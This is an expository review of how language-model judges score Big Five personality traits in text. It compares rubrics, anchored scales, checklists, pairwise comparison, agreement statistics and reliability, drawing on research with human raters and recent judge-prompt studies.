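# Rubrics, pairwise comparison and judge panels for scoring personality traits in text with language models

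## Language models as judges of personality in text

A large language model can score how strongly a piece of writing shows a personality trait. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Psychologists use judges to score interviews, diaries and social media posts, and chatbot developers use them to check whether a system comes across as warm, anxious or talkative. The score depends on the text, but also on how the researcher words the prompt, what scale the prompt offers and how many models do the scoring.

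Most of this work uses the Big Five, the dominant model in personality psychology. Its five broad traits, or domains, are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each domain contains narrower traits called facets, such as gregariousness and assertiveness within extraversion. Items, the individual statements in a questionnaire, are the level below facets. "Am the life of the party" counts toward extraversion, and "Keep in the background" counts against it. The IPIP-50, a free public questionnaire, has ten items per domain (*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 2026), while the BFI-10 has two.

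The personality a text expresses can differ from its author's. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot play a woman called Alice. In two sample dialogues, they gave Alice an instruction on style but no personality. She writes about loneliness and trembling hands when told to be as emotional as possible, and ranks a friend's Monday tasks by deadline and effort when told to be as rational as possible. A reader would call the first Alice neurotic and the second conscientious, though the instructions specified neither trait. Nagao and colleagues therefore treat their scores as estimates of perceived expression and make no claim about a "true" personality.

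### Inside a judge prompt

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, altered the internal activations of chat models to push their answers up or down on one trait, then had a GPT model score the results. In one test question, the model has two free hours after a trip to the airport and can either meet friends at a café or read alone. A model pushed toward low extraversion chose to read and added, "I'm not much for socializing when I have some downtime."

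The judge receives this answer inside a fixed template. The template opens with an instruction to act impartially and rate how strongly the response reflects extraversion. A short description of the trait follows, which covers sociability, assertiveness, enthusiasm, positive affect, talkativeness and energy in social settings, and notes that other signs may count too. The scale comes next and runs from 1, a very low reflection of the trait, to 5, a very high one. The judge must then give an explanation of under 25 words, followed by the rating in a set format so that a script can extract it. The question and the answer are at the end of the template.

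The bookish answer would naturally score 1 or 2. On a set of questionnaire-style questions, the judge's extraversion ratings for Llama-3-8B averaged 1.5 when the researchers steered the model to be less extraverted, 2.7 without steering, and 4.5 when they steered it to be more extraverted.

The unsteered model's answer is harder to score. It also chooses the book, but it is long and cheerful, and it mentions a mystery novel and a wish to recharge. It could be a 2 or a 3. The template labels only the ends of the scale, so the judge has to choose between these scores without guidance, and another model might choose differently.

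Nagao and colleagues prompt their judge to read a ten-turn dialogue and score one speaker on all five domains at once, with three or four descriptive words or phrases per domain. Every point on the scale has a label, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is weak, the judge must choose 3. This rule stops the judge from guessing, but a 3 can then mean either that the speaker is moderately extraverted or that they revealed nothing either way.

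### The choices a designer makes

The two prompts differ on some design choices and coincide on others. The last column lists alternatives that neither of them uses.

| Choice | Café prompt | Dialogue prompt | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Six signs of the trait | Three or four words or phrases | Bare trait name; behavior described for each scale point |
| Scale | 1–5, ends labeled | 1–5, all points labeled | Three categories; decimals |
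| Reference examples | None | None | Texts with known scores |
| Level of detail | Domain | Domain | Facets; single items |
| Reasoning | Before the number | After the number | None; a longer analysis |
| Format | Direct score | Direct score | Pairwise comparison |
| Judges | One | One, with a second as a check | A panel with combined scores |

Neither prompt has an anchored rubric, a scale that describes observable behavior for each point. Labels such as "high" leave the judge to decide what that level looks like in a text.

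*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses only a coarse three-way label, on the grounds that a judge's numerical scores are unreliable at fine resolution. The judge's labels still matched human labels imperfectly, with a precision of 0.79 (the share of the judge's positive calls that were right) and a recall of 0.82 (the share of true cases it caught).

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) contains prompt material at two levels of detail, general descriptions of each domain and lists of questionnaire items. Zhu (2025) had models use interviews to predict both individual BFI-10 items and whole domains. The prompt in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* names six facets each for agreeableness and neuroticism but only three for openness, so the judge gets a more detailed description of some domains than of others.

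A language model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation given before the rating can shape it, while one given afterward can only justify it.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the one that shows more of the trait. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns many such picks into positions on one scale. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used seven commercial models as judges and averaged their scores.

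### Four standards for testing a judge

To evaluate a judge, researchers need an outside standard, or criterion. They use four, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

Ratings by human readers are the closest measure of trait expression itself, because the readers see the same text as the judge. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of judges rated the same 300 samples of chatbot behavior. The correlation between the average human rating and the average judge rating ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The low correlation for deference could mean that the judges missed what people saw, or that the people agreed too little among themselves for the judges to match their ratings.

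Comparing a judge's scores with authors' own questionnaire answers tests whether the judge can work out from the text how authors describe themselves. Even friends predict these self-descriptions only moderately well. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023), friends' ratings of Facebook users correlated with the users' self-reports at 0.30 on average, and GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28. For conscientiousness, GPT-4 and the friends agreed with each other more than either did with the users. So a judge's scores may roughly match an outside observer's ratings and still match self-reports poorly.

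Results on this criterion vary widely. Wright and colleagues report that scores from streams of thought and video diaries converged with self-report at least as well as established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-5 mini with 518 interview transcripts and found almost no agreement. The highest correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and the correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. They suggest that the kind of text may partly explain the difference between the two studies, since their participants answered set prompts while Wright's spoke more freely.

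Generated text allows a third criterion, a trait profile set in advance. *PsychAdapter* describes a method for generating text from numerical trait scores. A researcher can set extraversion to +3 or −3 and hold the other four domains at 0, the population mean. A good judge should rank the resulting texts correctly on extraversion and keep its other four scores roughly constant. Texts by real authors don't allow such a clean check. However, the set score describes the generator's input, and the text may express more or less of the trait than that score indicates.

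The weakest of the four is a plain instruction to a generating model, such as "You are active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative." It specifies a direction but not an amount, and the rest of the prompt also affects the output. Nagao and colleagues gave their chatbot different roles, from casual chat to selling microwave ovens. The trait instruction explained about 93% of the variation in judged neuroticism but only 5% in agreeableness. For openness, the role explained more (42%) than the instruction to be open (25%). If a chatbot told to be imaginative is also playing a salesperson, a judge that gives it a middling openness score could well be right. Comparing scores with the instruction therefore tests the generator and the judge together, and a mismatch could come from either.

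### Measures of agreement

Once there is a criterion, or a second judge, someone has to put a number on the agreement. The usual statistics can give very different answers for the same scores. Suppose two judges rate four texts for extraversion:

| Text | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, even if one set is consistently higher than the other. Here it is a perfect 1.00. The mean absolute error is the average gap between paired scores, which here is one point on a five-point scale.

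The intraclass correlation is a ratio of variances, the variance of interest divided by the total. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out two versions that matter for judges. The absolute-agreement version is

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between judges + noise)

and the consistency version drops the middle term of the denominator, so that a constant gap between judges costs nothing. For the table, absolute agreement comes to 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.50 + 0) = 0.77, and consistency is 1.00.

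Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines disagreement between numerical scores as their squared difference. In the table, the squared difference for each text is 1, and the average across all pairs of the eight scores is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. A wider gap between the judges' scores lowers agreement further. If judge A gave three texts 1, 2 and 3 and judge B gave them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would still be 1.00, but absolute agreement would fall to 0.33 and alpha to exactly 0.

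Whether a constant gap between raters matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, which concerns human ratings of photographs, explains that researchers can ignore the gap when they want the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but not when they want every face above a fixed score. The same applies to texts. Such gaps also occur with language models. In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), chatbot agents rated their own agreeableness more than a full standard deviation lower than observers did.

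Unlike raw percentages, alpha also corrects for agreement by chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers make ten yes-or-no judgments and agree on six. Because most of their answers are "no", they would often agree by chance, so alpha is only 0.095. The correction is smaller in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), where students labeled statements by the trait they indicate, with a raw agreement of 0.71 and an alpha of 0.57.

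Correlations shrink when the texts hardly differ. Nagao and colleagues scored their English dialogues with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini. Agreeableness had one of the smallest errors between the judges (0.30 points) but by far the lowest correlation (0.50), while extraversion had the largest error (0.57) and a correlation of 0.82. Probably most of the chatbots were about equally polite, which left little variation for the judges to agree on. The errors are also based on averages over 20 dialogues, which removes noise, while the correlations are based on single dialogues. The 300 samples of chatbot behavior above were chosen to spread the scores out, so their correlations are likely higher than a random sample would give.

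### The ceiling set by unreliable measures

Revelle's chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* starts from the idea that every observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is a property of a single measure. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores and so would recur on a second measurement. Researchers can split the remaining variance into components, one per source of error. A judge that always rates one point too high can still be perfectly reliable, because a constant error recurs every time.

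Random error in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of judge × reliability of criterion)

The true correlation between a judge's scores and a criterion cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the judge has a reliability of 0.80 and the criterion has a reliability of 0.45, the product is 0.36, and the observed correlation cannot exceed 0.60 even if the judge captures the trait perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then be a strong result, equivalent to 0.83 with error-free measures.

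These figures are realistic. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, the internal consistency of the BFI-10, a common estimate of reliability, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. If the judge's reliability were 0.80, the highest correlations it could reach with the questionnaire would be about 0.59 and 0.74. The prompted GPT-5 mini's correlation of 0.16 for conscientiousness rises only to about 0.21 after correction, so noise in the questionnaire explains little of its failure. A version of GPT-4.1 mini that the same team trained on part of the interviews reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness on the rest, which is close to the most that such a short questionnaire allows.

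The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This may be roughly true of human ratings and self-reports, but two language models may make the same errors. If both wrongly score long answers as extraverted, this shared error can push the correlation between their scores above the supposed ceiling.

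## What research on human raters found about rating formats

Industrial psychologists and exam boards have long known that two raters can give different scores to the same piece of work. They tried to fix this by describing each point on the scale, so that a 4 means the same to everyone, or by asking raters which of two pieces of work is better instead of asking for a number. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from ratings of job performance and school essays, and very little concerns personality traits.

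### Building a behaviorally anchored scale

Psychologists wanted to improve on the graphic rating scale, a row of numbers with labels such as "poor", "fair" and "excellent". The textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 1* gives the usual complaint that "good communication skills" may mean different things for a salesperson and a software developer.

In 1963 Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall, who were working on ratings of nurses, published a procedure for replacing such labels with examples of behavior:

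1. People who know the work write down incidents that illustrate each dimension, from very good to very bad.
2. A second group receives the incidents in mixed order and assigns each one to the dimension it seems to illustrate. Smith and Kendall called this retranslation, because translators check a text in a similar way, by having someone else translate it back.
3. The researchers drop every incident that the second group does not return to its original dimension.
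4. Judges rate how much of the quality each remaining incident shows. The researchers drop incidents on which the judges disagree widely and place the rest on the scale at their average rating.

The same steps would work for a trait. As an invented example, suppose researchers want a five-point scale for assertiveness, and one group has written incidents for this and several other traits. Another 20 people then assign each incident to a trait. Judges rate the incidents that at least 15 of the 20 assign to assertiveness, and the researchers keep those whose ratings have a standard deviation below 1.

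| Incident | Assigned to assertiveness | Average rating | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the landlord that the rent increase breaks the lease and refuses to pay it | 19 | 4.7 | 0.5 | Anchor near 5 |
| Suggests another restaurant, then goes along with the group | 16 | 3.1 | 0.6 | Anchor near 3 |
| Gets the wrong meal, eats it and says nothing | 18 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Anchor near 1 |
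| Calls a colleague's idea stupid in a meeting | 8 | – | – | Dropped |
| Asks for a raise by email after two weeks of drafting | 17 | 3.2 | 1.4 | Dropped |

The insult fails at step 3, because most of the second group take it as a sign of low agreeableness. The email fails at step 4, because everyone agrees that it is about assertiveness, but some judges notice the request and others notice the two weeks. A researcher who wrote the scale alone might well have kept both examples.

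A rater will rarely see the exact incidents described in the anchors, so Smith and Kendall worded each anchor as something a person at that level "could be expected" to do. If a diary writer tells her gym that she will stop paying until it repairs the showers, the rater has to decide whether she could also be expected to stand up to the landlord in the anchor.

### Anchored scales in appraisals and interviews

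An anchored scale can perform better than a plain one simply because its designers chose the dimensions more carefully. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) describes a design that separates the effect of the anchors from the effect of the choice of dimensions. It compares full Smith-Kendall scales with scales that have the same dimensions but no anchors, and with scales whose dimensions the researchers picked in advance.

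Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed this research in 1980. Landy recalled some thirty years later that they had considered hundreds of articles and concluded that performance rating was much more complicated than it might appear. Decades of work on formats had produced no clear improvement on the plain scale, and they proposed a moratorium on such work. The National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991) credits them with starting a shift away from studying the statistical properties of scales, on the argument that the search for rating errors had reached diminishing returns. Some work on formats continued. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* describes two experiments in which evaluative scales had advantages for administrative decisions and descriptive scales for helping employees develop.

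The results were probably disappointing because unclear scales were only a small part of the problem. A supervisor who fills in an annual appraisal has seen only some of the employee's work and forgotten much of it, and may also want to be kind or to protect someone's bonus. Anchors can clarify what a 4 means, but they can't make up for missing observations or remove a reason to be generous.

Structured interviews avoid some of this because every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewer can score each answer soon after hearing it, against anchors written for that question. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) summarizes a 2002 meta-analysis by Taylor and Small of 19 studies of interviews about past behavior. Interview scores correlated with job performance at 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without them. Reliability between interviewers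 was 0.77 with anchors and 0.73 without.

The gain in reliability explains only a small part of the gain in prediction. By Spearman's formula, a rise in reliability from 0.73 to 0.77 multiplies a correlation by √(0.77/0.73), or 1.03, which would lift 0.26 only to 0.27. The anchors may also direct interviewers to behavior that matters on the job, an explanation Levashina and colleagues also consider likely. But the meta-analysis compared different studies rather than the same interviews scored in two ways, and employers who write anchors may run better interviews in general.

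Two studies in the same review tested anchors more directly. Maurer (2002) found that anchors improved agreement between raters and the accuracy of their ratings, and that job experts using them did no better than novices. Reilly and colleagues (2006) found that anchors reduced bias against applicants with disabilities. A five-point scale with an anchor at every point was less prone to this bias than one with anchors only at the ends, like the scale in the café prompt. Nobody had yet established whether examples make better anchors than general descriptions, or whether long anchors are better than short ones.

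Exam boards in England give essay markers detailed descriptions of each level of performance, train them, and include already-marked scripts among the ones they mark as a check. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reports that these efforts have been less successful than hoped. This is a reason not to expect too much from anchors, even when the rater has the whole text.

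The evidence on traits is thin and contradictory, and it concerns interview structure as a whole, which includes more than anchors. In one study that Levashina and colleagues review, interviewers' personality ratings correlated with applicants' self-ratings at 0.37 in structured interviews and 0.22 in unstructured ones. Another, by Blackman, found the reverse, with correlations of 0.50 in structured interviews and 0.61 in unstructured ones. Blackman's interviewers also agreed more with the applicants' close friends when the interview was unstructured (0.56 against 0.43). A free conversation may reveal more of a person than a fixed list of questions does. If so, the format of the scale matters less than what the rater gets to see.

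### Comparing instead of rating

The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. In his account, an essay makes a somewhat different impression each time someone reads it. Readers will therefore often reverse their ranking of two essays that are close in quality but rarely of two that are far apart, so the proportion of comparisons each essay wins indicates how much they differ. Researchers now usually use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these wins into scores.

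Comparison also cancels differences in strictness, since a strict marker and a lenient one can still prefer the same essay. The task is meant to be quick as well. Walland and Benton told experienced examiners not to re-mark the essays and said a gut reaction was fine.

Carlson and Montgomery (2017), in *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, applied the method to political texts. They hired online workers, whose individual ratings can be biased and unreliable, and validated the scores on advertisements for US Senate candidates and State Department human rights reports. For the advertisements, workers saw two at a time and chose the more negative one. A public data file, *cm comparisons*, contains 9,528 of these choices. Of the human studies here, this one is closest to scoring trait expression, because readers perceive negativity in a text, as they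 do warmth or anxiety.

### How many comparisons each text needs

The obvious drawback is the number of pairs. A hundred texts form 4,950 of them, and doubling the number of texts roughly quadruples that figure. Fortunately, researchers need only a fraction of the pairs. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that reliability depended mainly on how many comparisons each text appeared in. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, later collected the original decisions from 101 sets of comparisons and arrived at a somewhat more lenient rule. Each comparison involves two texts, so the total is half the number of appearances:

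| Guideline | Appearances per text | Comparisons for 100 texts | Typical reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | 500–700 | 0.70 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | 0.80 or more |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | 0.90 |

Reliability in this table means scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated scores that remains after subtracting their estimated error. It is calculated from a single set of comparisons. A stricter check splits the assessors randomly into two groups, computes scores from each group separately, and correlates the two sets of scores. Across the 101 data sets, the median scale separation reliability was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. The gap is partly due to each group's scores using only half the data, but Kinnear and colleagues still advise researchers to aim for a scale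 separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

More comparisons do not always help. Three data sets fell short of 0.8 even though each item appeared in over 100 comparisons. In these, ordinary consumers chose between samples of cold-brew coffee, ice cream or pizza. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that people don't agree on what tastes good. A trait that readers understand in different ways could have the same problem.

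### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Adaptive comparative judgment uses the results of earlier comparisons to pair essays of similar standing. This avoids comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one, which seems wasteful because the winner is obvious. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97.

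Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate measured reliability. Adaptive pairing produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

This can happen even if the judges toss a coin each time. After a few rounds, some essays have three wins and others have three losses, just by luck. The algorithm then pairs essays with similar records, so the two groups seldom meet again and few later results can correct the gap between them. The scores end up far too spread out, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences between essays.

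Bramley and a colleague later tested this inflation on real English essays by 16-year-olds. The adaptive design gave a reliability of 0.97. Judges also compared every possible pair for a subset of the essays, and with the inflation removed, reliability fell to 0.84. A separate, non-adaptive study gave a reliability of 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures. In the data that Kinnear and colleagues collected, reliability was also higher with adaptive pairing, averaging 0.92 compared with 0.85 without it, among sets with up to about 50 appearances per text.

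### Why comparison works, and for whom

Even without this inflation, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from comparing. An essay that appears in 20 comparisons has usually been read by several people, while an ordinary exam essay has one marker. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, argue that the method's strength comes from collecting many quick judgments of each script. If so, several quick direct scores might work as well. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that the method is increasingly used, even in high-stakes testing, despite relatively little research on it.

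Language models lack some of the human weaknesses that anchors and comparisons may compensate for, most clearly limited memory. A model judge has the whole text in its prompt, although it may still overlook details in a very long transcript. In this respect it is more like an interviewer than a supervisor, so the interview results are probably the better guide to how much anchors would help it. However, interview anchors are written for one particular question, while a trait rubric has to cover whatever the writer chose to talk about.

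Fatigue also doesn't affect a model that scores each text in a fresh prompt, because its earlier scores have no effect on later ones. If comparisons help people mainly by making each decision less tiring, that benefit doesn't extend to the model. When many texts share one prompt, however, earlier texts can influence later scores.

Rater-specific standards also apply to language models, but mostly as differences between models. Two models may differ in strictness as two examiners do, and one model may be stricter with one prompt wording than with another. Anchors could bring the scores closer together, and pairwise comparisons would cancel out any constant difference in strictness.

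The analogy with human raters is weakest when judgments are pooled. Averaging twenty judgments from a group of people cancels out many personal quirks. If all twenty come from the same model, averaging reduces random variation but probably won't remove a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers. The guidelines on the number of comparisons reflect how noisy human assessors are and how much they differ from one another. A very consistent model might reach a reliability of 0.90 with far fewer comparisons, but its bias would account for part of that figure.

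Inflation from adaptive pairing, by contrast, does not depend on human weaknesses. Bramley and Wheadon produced it with random data, so it can occur with any judge. Researchers who let an algorithm choose which pairs a language model compares should therefore check the scores against a separate set of randomly chosen pairs.

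## Experiments on rubrics, rating scales and reference examples

Anchored scales helped human interviewers a little. A researcher can test whether they also help a language model by scoring the same texts with and without anchors and comparing both sets of scores with human ratings. But trait studies usually use one prompt throughout. The most thorough comparison of prompts covers the sentiment and toxicity of short texts, so much of the evidence on anchors, scales and examples applies to personality only by analogy.

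### Three ways to describe a trait to a judge

The café prompt by Bhandari and colleagues consists of a trait name and a few factors. For neuroticism, the factors are emotional instability, anxiety, moodiness, vulnerability to stress and negative affect. The judge has to decide how much each factor counts.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge much more guidance. It tests whether user simulators, which are models that play the part of a particular person, act the way their personas describe themselves. Each persona fills in a questionnaire and then answers 18 open questions, three for each of six facets. Every question has its own rubric that describes the behavior at each of five levels. On one assertiveness question, a persona scores 1 if it almost never states a view and follows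 others throughout, 3 if it states a view but leaves the decision to others, and 5 if it steers others toward what it wants and keeps trying to persuade them when they disagree.

The judge briefly analyzes the answer, picks the anchor that fits best and quotes three to five passages as evidence. It may score to one decimal place. Under the scoring rules, vivid writing and length must not affect the score, and an answer that fits only the low anchors gets a 1 or 2 however detailed it is. The judge must also look for evidence against a high score before giving one. Zhang and colleagues run the judge three times on each answer and average the results.

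A checklist replaces the single rating with several yes-or-no questions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used checklists to study how a role such as cardiologist or data scientist changes a chatbot's work. They scored the quality of the work and how well the chatbot played its role, not Big Five traits, but the method could serve for traits too. One prompt has a model write three to seven questions about a given quality, avoiding any that every coherent answer would pass. Another prompt presents the questions to the judge one at a time. The judge answers yes, no or not applicable, quotes a short piece of evidence and adds a sentence or two of reasoning. The answers then become a score from 1 to 5:

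score = 1 + 4 × (yes answers / applicable questions)

In an invented example, a persona describes a group decision: "I said the cabin was too far for a weekend and sent everyone a closer one. Tom wanted the lake, so I left it and paid my share." A judge would rate this text for extraversion as a whole under the café prompt and for assertiveness under the other two. The checklist questions are also invented.

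| Prompt | How the judge gets to a score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trait name with factors | Weighs a trip with friends against a quick retreat, along with enthusiasm, talkativeness and energy | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Anchored levels | Finds a clear reason, as at level 4, but also a retreat after one objection, as at level 2; settles on level 3 | About 3 |
| Checklist | States a preference: yes. Gives a reason: yes. Tries again after an objection: no. Wins anyone over: no | 1 + 4 × 2/4 = 3 |

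The anchors and the checklist agree on this answer, but the checklist counts every question equally. It would also give a 3 to someone who demands the closer cabin, offers no reason, demands it again after Tom objects and still loses. Most readers would probably call that person more assertive. Anchored levels can account for this difference, but they force a choice when a text combines features of several levels. Requiring quotations is also a problem because a two-sentence answer hardly contains three separate pieces of evidence.

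Zhang and colleagues could write such specific anchors because they also wrote the questions. Anchors for diaries or social media posts will have to be vaguer.

Zhang and colleagues used the anchored prompt to score 75 well-known people and fictional characters, then compared the scores with votes from users of the website Personality Database. The correlation was 0.60 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 0.58 with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM-5.2. The detailed anchors may be why the judges did about equally well, but the study did not include a run on a bare prompt for comparison.

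Among personas built from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the judge's respectfulness scores correlated with the personas' own questionnaire answers at 0.79. Lin's concordance coefficient, which also falls when one set of scores is higher or more spread out than the other, was only 0.43. So the judge put the personas in a similar order to the questionnaire, but its scores were higher or lower overall or had a different spread. The rule about looking for evidence against high scores might contribute to this. The personas might also behave differently from how they describe themselves. Neither the questionnaire nor the website votes are ratings of the answers themselves, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

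### Human agreement with a checklist

Ji and colleagues compared their judge with three human annotators, who answered the checklist questions for 100 pairs of chatbot responses without knowing which response in each pair came from a chatbot with a role. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement between the judge and a single annotator. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the yes-or-no answers and, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance.

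| Quality | Kappa on single questions | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects the assigned role's perspective and values | 0.77–0.83 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Expert depth | 0.76–0.78 | 0.84–0.89 |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36–0.54 | 0.37–0.48 |
| Consistent style across turns | 0.06–0.51 | 0.36–0.69 |
| All eight qualities | 0.60–0.70 | 0.70–0.77 |

Overall, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.62). Agreement was highest for the quality in the first row, which is the closest to a personality trait. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned role gave everyone an explicit point of reference. Agreement was much lower for tone, although the judge used the same yes-or-no format, and the annotators also disagreed with each other about it. A checklist therefore seems to work when its questions are about things a reader can point to, such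 as whether someone raised an objection again, rather than qualities closer to tone, such as whether someone sounds warm.

The annotators worked with checklists that a model had written, so these figures show that the judge applies a given list much as people do, but not that the list covers what people mean by the quality. The checklists didn't go through a step like Smith and Kendall's retranslation. A model that writes questions about assertiveness could include one that measures rudeness, and every annotator would still answer it the same way as the judge.

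Checklists also don't remove the differences between judges. Ji and colleagues had four models score the same 200 pairs of responses with the same questions. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the chatbot slightly more consistent in its work from turn to turn when it had a role, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated it clearly less consistent.

### Prompt detail in ratings of sentiment and toxicity

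*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) systematically compares detailed prompts with simple ones, which neither of these studies does. The researchers had a model write 600 short texts of varying sentiment and 600 of varying toxicity, and hired people to rate them from 1 to 7, with ten raters per text for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. They used the average rating as the criterion. After setting some texts aside as examples, they tested ten judge models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on the remaining 501 sentiment texts and 521 toxicity texts.

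Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested each model with three prompts. The base prompt has a brief instruction and the scale, such as 1 for very negative, 4 for neutral and 7 for very positive. The short prompt has fuller instructions and three texts with their scores. The long prompt adds a description of the scale points, scoring principles, a step-by-step reasoning procedure and more examples. They combined every prompt with four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimals, and 0 to 100. This made 120 judge setups for each quality. They converted all scores to the 1–7 scale before comparing them with the human averages.

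For sentiment, the prompt made almost no difference. Krippendorff's alpha between judge and human scores stayed between 0.963 and 0.964. For toxicity, more detail helped:

| Prompt | Sentiment: error per text | Toxicity: alpha | Toxicity: error per text | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: bias without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39 | 0.910 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Short | 0.37 | 0.916 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
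| Long | 0.36 | 0.941 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Error per text is the mean absolute error, in points on the 1–7 scale. Bias is the absolute difference between a judge's average score and the human average.

Much of the improvement came from one scale that the judges misread. On a scale from −3 to 3, a harmless text should get −3 for toxicity, but a judge may well choose 0 because it looks like "neutral" or "none". Converted to the 1–7 scale, that 0 becomes a 4, which meant "moderately toxic" to the human raters. With this scale the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The same scale caused no special trouble for sentiment, which has a real neutral midpoint. Longer prompts, which explain what the numbers mean, fixed most of the problem with toxicity.

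Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute the gain in agreement largely to this repair. That explanation fits the bias, which hardly depends on the prompt once the −3 to 3 scale is excluded, but it fits the error on individual texts less well. By their counts, the error on the other three scales exceeded half a point in 29 of 30 setups with the base prompt, 27 with the short prompt and 14 with the long one. So the long prompt also made judges more accurate on scales that did not need the repair.

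It is impossible to tell which part of the long prompt produced the gain, because the descriptions, principles, reasoning steps and extra examples were all added together. The long prompt may have helped by giving the judge the same information as the human raters, who saw a description next to each of the seven points. The short prompt described only points 1 and 7. In that case, the gain would come less from the anchors themselves than from giving the judge and the raters the same definition of the scale. A judge that is compared with human ratings of a trait starts at a disadvantage if it doesn't have the raters' instructions.

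The next table shows how much a judge's bias shifts when only one design choice changes. Each cell gives the average and largest shift, in points on the 1–7 scale.

| Changed alone | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 / 0.24 | 0.19 / 0.93 | 0.07 / 0.29 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.44 |
| Judge model | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.53 |

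Changing the rating scale can shift a judge's toxicity scores by nearly a full point, about 15% of the range, but almost all of this shift comes from the scale with the misleading zero. Among the other three scales, the choice matters less than the prompt or the model. The average shifts are also small in absolute terms and would matter mainly where texts have to pass a fixed cutoff.

Personality is probably more like toxicity than sentiment in this respect. The human raters agreed well on sentiment (alpha 0.86) and less well on toxicity (0.68). Students who labeled personality statements in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* reached only 0.57. If detailed prompts help most with qualities that people find hard to judge, they should help a trait judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff generally recommend minimal prompts, but that advice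 fits their sentiment results better than their toxicity results.

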